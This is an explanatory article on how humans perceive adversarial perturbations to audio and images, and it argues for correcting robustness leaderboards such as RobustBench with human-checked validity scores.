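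In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) set a stricter limit, keeping the noise at least 12 decibels below the calculated threshold, or at most a quarter of its amplitude. Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers tried to tell clean clips from attacked ones and scored 59% on average, where chance is 50%. In an analysis that allowed for differences between listeners and between clips, the lower bound was 47.8%, so the score is not significantly above chance. The result is also too imprecise to show that experts cannot hear the noise, since the true rate could be as high as 70% if the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical.

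The same people transcribed speech before and after a noise-removal model processed it. They understood the attacked recordings reasonably well but almost nothing of the model's output. Their word accuracy was at least 46 percentage points lower on the output than on the recordings, which is a very large human–model gap regardless of how audible the attack was.

### Hearing the noise but not the model's error

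As with images, people can notice an attack without changing their answer. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) had 22 listeners transcribe speech in a soundproofed room. They got 12.59% of words wrong in the originals and 12.61% in the attacked versions, and nobody could make out the phrase the recogniser output. But when 30 people rated sound quality with the original available, they usually preferred it. In *SirenAttack* (2019), people recognised 93.5% of clean spoken commands and 92% of attacked ones. They never heard the model's wrong answer, although many found the attacked clips at least a little noisy.

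At some volumes, people can notice speech without understanding it. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) added misleading speech to videos and had 16 people listen at seven volumes. The last column shows how often the attack succeeded against an AI model answering questions about videos.

| Relative volume of added speech | People noticed it | People understood every word | Attack succeeded |
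|---|---|---|---|
| Muted | – | – | 18.3% |
| 0.05 | 22.7% | 0% | 21.9% |
| 0.25 | 69.6% | 4.3% | 32.3% |
| 2 | 100% | 82.6% | 54.7% |

At a volume of 0.25, most people heard a voice but few could follow it, while the attack's success rate against the model had already risen by 14 points. The result at the lowest volume is harder to interpret because the listeners apparently rated no muted clips. In the study by Qin and colleagues, 19% of answers reported noise in clean recordings, so much of the 22.7% could be false alarms.

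Separate ratings are also more specific than a general verdict of "low quality". In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026), 20 listeners gave an earlier method, AudioShield, 2.63 for sound quality, 3.32 for preserving the words and 1.66 for preserving the speaker's voice. The paper says the noise made the words almost unrecognisable, but judging by the scores, the voice seems to have suffered far more.

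### Which lessons from images carry over

Researchers still need ratings of unaltered inputs from the same people. When Qin and colleagues made their attack robust to simulated room echoes, listeners heard noise in 83% of the masked clips, but reports of noise in clean clips fell from 19% to 6%. The obvious noise in other clips probably made the clean ones sound cleaner. In the SCOOTER study of images, subtle attacks seemed to do the opposite, making people doubt real photographs.

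Warnings also affect whether people notice an attack. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) asked 25 people per clip first whether anything sounded abnormal, then whether they heard words, and finally which of eight phrases it contained. Even then, only one or two people chose the right phrase for each of five of the six clips, when guessing would produce about three. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) used a similar sequence for altered research papers and found that readers had difficulty locating synonym changes even after they knew about the tampering. Edits may therefore be easier to find in Dyrmishi and colleagues' short reviews than in a long document.

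Matched controls are harder to build for sound than for images. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared its noise with white noise of equal energy, and 20 listeners preferred the adversarial noise. But white noise spreads its energy across all frequencies, including those where the speech does little to mask it, so the two noises can have equal energy without being equally loud. Playing the perturbation backwards, like flipping it in the image experiments, would not work either, because it would move the perturbation away from the sounds that hide it. A better control would keep the perturbation's level at each moment and frequency and scramble only the fine timing of its waves.

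Playback equipment can affect whether people notice an audio attack, just as screen size can for images. *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* (2026) tested low-frequency noise by having 112 students rate complete recordings at a fixed volume, through either headphones or loudspeakers. This was a sensible precaution because small loudspeakers reproduce low frequencies poorly, so listeners could miss a noise they would hear on better equipment.

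## Building a robustness benchmark with a human reference

RobustBench, the best-known robustness leaderboard for images, involves no human participants. It ranks more than 120 models by running AutoAttack on each one within a fixed norm budget and counting how often the model still gives the original label. In a benchmark with a human reference, people also see the attacked images, and their answers can change a model's score and rank.

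### The records so far

RobustBench's main tests use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a 2019 model in RobustBench's library has a robust accuracy of 59.53%. Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record from 71.07% to 73.71% in 2024. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues then reported 75.28% in *MeanSparse* (2024), and 62.12% on ImageNet, up from the previous record of 59.56%. Newer entries may have passed these 2024 records.

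The MeanSparse figures may be somewhat too high. The method takes an already robust network and adds a step that suppresses small variations in its features. Such a step can also flatten the gradients that most of AutoAttack's methods follow, so part of the gain could come from a weakened attack. RobustBench's maintainers invite outside researchers to check for this with adaptive attacks, which target a particular defence, and they want to list the best known robust accuracy for every model.

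A better attack cannot solve the other problem with these figures, which is that they all rely on the original labels.

### Rescoring the 2024 record

Suppose people look at the attacked images and find that a share i of them are invalid. Let R be the model's published robust accuracy, and c the share of the invalid images on which it still gives the original label. Its robust accuracy on the valid images is then

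R_valid = (R − i·c) / (1 − i)

For the 2024 CIFAR-10 record, R is 73.71%, and the human scores that Bartoldson and colleagues collected suggest that i is about 10%. If the benchmark marked the model wrong on every invalid image, c is 0 and the corrected score is 0.7371/0.9, or 81.9%. If the model kept the original label on all of them, c is 1 and the corrected score is 70.8%. The correction raises the score only if c is smaller than R.

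The 81.9% is probably too high, because people sometimes misread valid images too. If we count only the 727 images that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid, i is 7.3% and the formula gives their corrected score of 79.49%.

Even this figure may be too high, because nobody checked the 7,371 images that the model got right. Any invalid image among them is a case of excessive invariance that the benchmark counts as a correct answer. Checking only the model's failures can never lower the score, because it can only remove failures.

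If 3% of the unchecked images were invalid, the corrected score would be 79.0%, and if 10% were, it would be 77.7%. The true share may well be small for this model, because an attack that adds features people recognise will often change a robust model's answer too, so the image counts as a failure. But the share could be large for a rigid model, like the certified digit classifier that kept its answers when people changed theirs.

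A modest sample would be enough. If people checked 300 of the 7,371 images and found six invalid, the invalid rate would be 2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%. The corrected score would then be 79.2%, or between 78.8% and 79.4% across the interval. The attack program would need to save its strongest failed attempt on each of these images, since raters could not judge the attack from the clean photograph.

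Researchers can also rescore some invalid images instead of leaving them out. On 39% of the 727, or about 284, most of the human raters made the same mistake as the model. If the benchmark treated their shared answer as the new label, the model would gain 284 correct answers and score 7,655/9,557, or 80.1%. This credits a model for giving the same answer as people when the image changes, although three raters are too few to establish a new label.

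### Why each model needs its own check

Bartoldson and colleagues propose that the CIFAR-10 benchmark exclude the images that AutoAttack can make invalid. But if everyone used their list of 727 images, it would favour their own model, because that model got every image on the list wrong.

Suppose another model has a robust accuracy of 72% and gives the original label on 300 of the 727. On the shortened test, it would get 6,900 out of 9,273 right, or 74.4%. Shortening the test would therefore increase the record model's lead from 1.7 to 5.1 percentage points.

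Those 300 points might have been valid for the rival model. AutoAttack computes a different perturbation for each model, so a photograph of a deer that looks like a frog after the attack on the record model may still look like a deer after the attack on the rival. Which images are invalid depends on both the model and the attack, so a list made for one model does not apply to another.

Reusing the same attacked images to test every later model would not work either, because those models would face only transferred attacks, which are usually weaker, and developers could train on the saved images. Fresh checks also become more necessary as models improve, since attacks on more robust networks tend to change more of the features that people use.

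### Contests and requirements that already include people

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) sets out the rules of a contest with no perturbation budget. A defender submits a model that sorts pictures into birds and bicycles and may decline to answer. An attacker may submit any picture, as long as human judges agree unanimously that it clearly shows a bird or a bicycle. A single confident mistake breaks the defence. To stop defenders from winning by never answering, the rules limit how many ordinary pictures a model may decline.

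The contest doesn't rely on an original label, so it covers both oversensitivity and excessive invariance. If an attacker repaints a bird as a bicycle and the model still classifies it as a bird, the model is wrong. The unanimity rule excludes invalid images, but it also excludes every borderline one. The larger drawback for a leaderboard is that the result is pass or fail, so a model that took a year to break gets the same result as one that took an afternoon.

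In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2022) set the requirement that a change to an image should not affect a vision system's decision if it does not affect people's. About 2,000 participants labelled images altered by eight common transformations. The researchers used the answers to work out how much visible change people tolerate, then tested 13 classifiers over the same range. One version of the requirement is that the model stays as accurate as it was before the change. Another is only that it keeps its earlier answers, right or wrong, which engineers can test without labels.

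A single threshold says nothing about images beyond it, where people do worse but still recognise many objects. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, therefore compared whole curves. With 7,718 participants and 14 kinds of corruption, they measured accuracy from the untouched image to complete distortion. One of their two scores is, in essence,

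1 − (area by which the model's curve falls below the human curve) / (area under the human curve)

The second score measures how far the model exceeds people. Suppose the area under the human curve is 0.70, and the model falls short by an area of 0.14 on badly corrupted images but exceeds people by 0.05 on mildly corrupted ones. The first score is 0.80. Comparing average accuracy would give 0.61 against 0.70, or 87%, because the model's surplus on mildly corrupted images would offset part of its shortfall on badly corrupted ones. Shen and colleagues concluded that the gap between networks and people was larger than earlier benchmarks had suggested.

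Both studies drew their corruptions at random instead of searching for the worst case, so a model could match people on both tests and still fail on every image under PGD. Both also measured visible change with a computed image-quality score, which has the weaknesses of any perceptual metric. Fitting a limit to human answers also works for attacks, provided that researchers show people attacked images when they set the limit.

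### What shape tests add

In September 2026, Kato, He and colleagues published a comparison of people and more than 200 networks in *iScience*. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), the team altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories to separate visual cues. Some images became plain black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, with no outline. A third kind filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which destroyed its overall shape. The networks consistently did worse than people on silhouettes, and none reproduced the human pattern across all conditions.

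Because these images don't target any particular model, researchers can use the same set for hundreds of networks and reuse the human answers. A test with 240 images is better at separating people from networks than at ranking the networks, because a network with 50% accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of about six points either way.

Networks trained on ImageNet have long been known to rely more on texture than people do. On pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) reports a texture bias of 57.1% to 82.8% for these networks, depending on their design, whereas people go almost entirely by shape.

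It is less clear whether more training data would close the gap. Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, reports that the *iScience* paper treats the problem as one of structure, not of data or scale. But more data seems to help networks recognize broken outlines, even if no network yet matches people on every shape test. In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) had 50 people and 1,038 networks identify objects from 12 categories in fragmented drawings. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, which appears to report the same experiment, found that most networks were close to chance unless they had trained on extremely large sets of images. Like people, the largest models also did better when the fragments lined up along the object's contour.

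Comparisons like these are less reliable when people and networks do different tasks. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, people identified 87% of shapes in images with conflicting textures, and networks only 35%. But the people were told to go by shape, while the networks simply classified the picture. The paper notes that the networks reached only 61% even when answers matching the texture also counted as correct. A real gap is therefore likely, though a network trained to ignore texture might recognise shapes in pictures where it now identifies neither the shape nor the texture.

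A shape test usefully supplements an attack benchmark because it can show that a model relies on different cues than people do. It can't replace that benchmark, since a network could name every silhouette correctly and still change its answer after a faint perturbation.

### A procedure for a human-checked benchmark

The following steps apply to an image classifier facing an attacker who can make small changes to a given picture. Other threats require different questions, for example when the altered picture must also look genuine.

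1. State what the attacker may change and what people have to decide. Here the question is which category the image shows, with "none of these" as an option and no time limit.
2. Attack several robust guide models at a range of budgets, have people label the results, and plot the share of images that keep their label at each budget. Choose the main budget from this curve, and report the model's accuracy at smaller and larger budgets too.
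3. Attack the model under test at those budgets. Save the successful attack on each image that fooled it, and the strongest failed attempt on each of the others.
4. Give people a random sample from both groups, mixed with unaltered images and with images in which the object really has changed. Sort the attacked images into valid, changed and unrecognisable by a rule fixed in advance.
5. Correct the model's robust accuracy for the invalid images in both groups. The share of valid images on which it changes its answer measures oversensitivity.
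6. Test excessive invariance on a separate set of images whose label people agree has changed. Report how often the model gives the new label and how often it keeps the old one.
7. Have a second group of people label the same sample, and report their score beside the model's, with an interval for each and for the difference.
8. Repeat steps 3 to 5 and step 7 for every new model.

Robust guide models matter in step 2 because their perturbations change people's answers at sizes where random noise and attacks on ordinary networks do not. A budget based on either of those would be too large for the strongest models.

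The choice of budget should also allow for sampling error. Suppose the benchmark requires at least 95% of images to stay valid, meaning that people still give them their original label, and people check 200 images at each budget. At 8/255, 192 images (96%) stay valid, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 92% to 98%, so the true share could easily be below the requirement. At 4/255, 198 stay valid and the interval starts at about 96%. The researchers should use 4/255 or check more images at 8/255.

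Step 6 needs its own images because AutoAttack searches only for changes that alter the model's answer. Researchers can make these images by hand or with targeted attacks on robust guide models, then keep the ones that people assign to the new category. The same images can be used to test many models because the human labels don't depend on the model, though searching separately for each model would find more of its failures. Researchers should report the result separately from robust accuracy, because averaging the two would make a useless model that never changes its answer look mediocre.

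This test matters more for models with heavy adversarial training. In preliminary results, Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks used during training also create invalid images. A network trained on these images with their original labels learns to ignore changes that people would notice.

### Reporting the human score

Even with the right images, the human score can vary greatly depending on how it is calculated. If each of five people is right on 80% of the images and their errors are independent, a majority vote among them is right on 94%. The individual average is suitable for comparing a model with one person checking pictures alone, and the majority vote for comparing it with a panel. A report should state which measure it uses and use it throughout.

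The people who decide which images are valid should not also supply the human score. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated average human accuracy at 90.46% on all images and 96.46% on the valid ones. Part of that rise is automatic, because the same raters' mistakes helped decide which images to remove. Using separate groups for the two tasks would avoid this. If there are too few people for two groups, each person can be scored on the images judged valid from everyone else's answers.

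The choice of rater also affects the result. GPT-4 gave the original label on only 44.12% of the images that fooled the record model, so using it in place of the three people would have lowered the reference from 90.46% to 85.31%. Ordinary participants would probably differ from three researchers as well. Bartoldson and colleagues put some of the images into an online quiz for others to answer. This is an inexpensive way to add raters, but quiz volunteers are not a random sample either.

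Researchers can calculate the confidence interval by bootstrapping the difference between the human and model scores, resampling both people and images. Resampling only the images would ignore the variation between raters. Each person should see only one version of a photograph, or see the attacked version before the clean one.

Since the attack reaches people only by transfer, a benchmark should also publish the score of a separately trained copy of the model to compare with the human score. Gaziv and colleagues found only a twofold difference in this comparison.

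### Are plain norm budgets good enough?

The case for plain budgets is mainly practical. Anyone with the model and the test images can run AutoAttack, now or in five years, and get nearly the same number without recruiting human participants. A norm also defines the permitted images exactly, which makes proofs possible. Nobody can prove that a network is right about every image that people would call a cat, because we can't define that set exactly.

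RobustBench's maintainers also argue that norm robustness is useful for reasons unrelated to security, including transfer learning, interpretability and generalisation. An engineer who wants a robust network because its features transfer well to a new task can choose a norm because it works, without knowing whether people would still recognise the attacked training images.

The argument is weaker when someone uses the score to describe how close a model is to people. A model with a robust accuracy of 74% may be unable to gain some of the remaining 26 points without giving answers that people would reject. A proof of robustness has the same limitation, because it guarantees an error wherever the human label changes within the budget.

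Cost is a fairly small obstacle, because collecting the human answers would cost far less than training a record-setting model. At the SCOOTER study's pay of about £9 an hour and pace of about seven seconds an image, five answers on each of 10,000 images would cost about £875 per model, before fees and excluded participants. A sample of 1,000 images would cost under £90 per model, or about £10,500 for 120 models. A sample is enough because the human answers are needed only to estimate the invalid shares, and the model's answers are already known for the whole test set.

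Repeatability is the harder problem, because next year's participants may be more careful than this year's or use larger screens, which would shift the scores even if the models had not changed. Including the same few hundred images in every round would let researchers detect such drift, much as examiners reuse some questions to compare one year's test with another's. The scores would still depend on who takes part, so a benchmark for a medical scanner might need radiologists, while one for a social network's photo filter might need ordinary users.

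A leaderboard can use both methods. It can generate attacks within the norm budget and publish the usual score, then add a human-checked score for the models where it could matter. For a network with 46% robust accuracy, even a 2% share of invalid images would change the score by about a point at most. At the top of the CIFAR-10 table, however, Bartoldson and colleagues made a correction of 5.8 points, more than twice their model's 2.6-point margin over the previous record.
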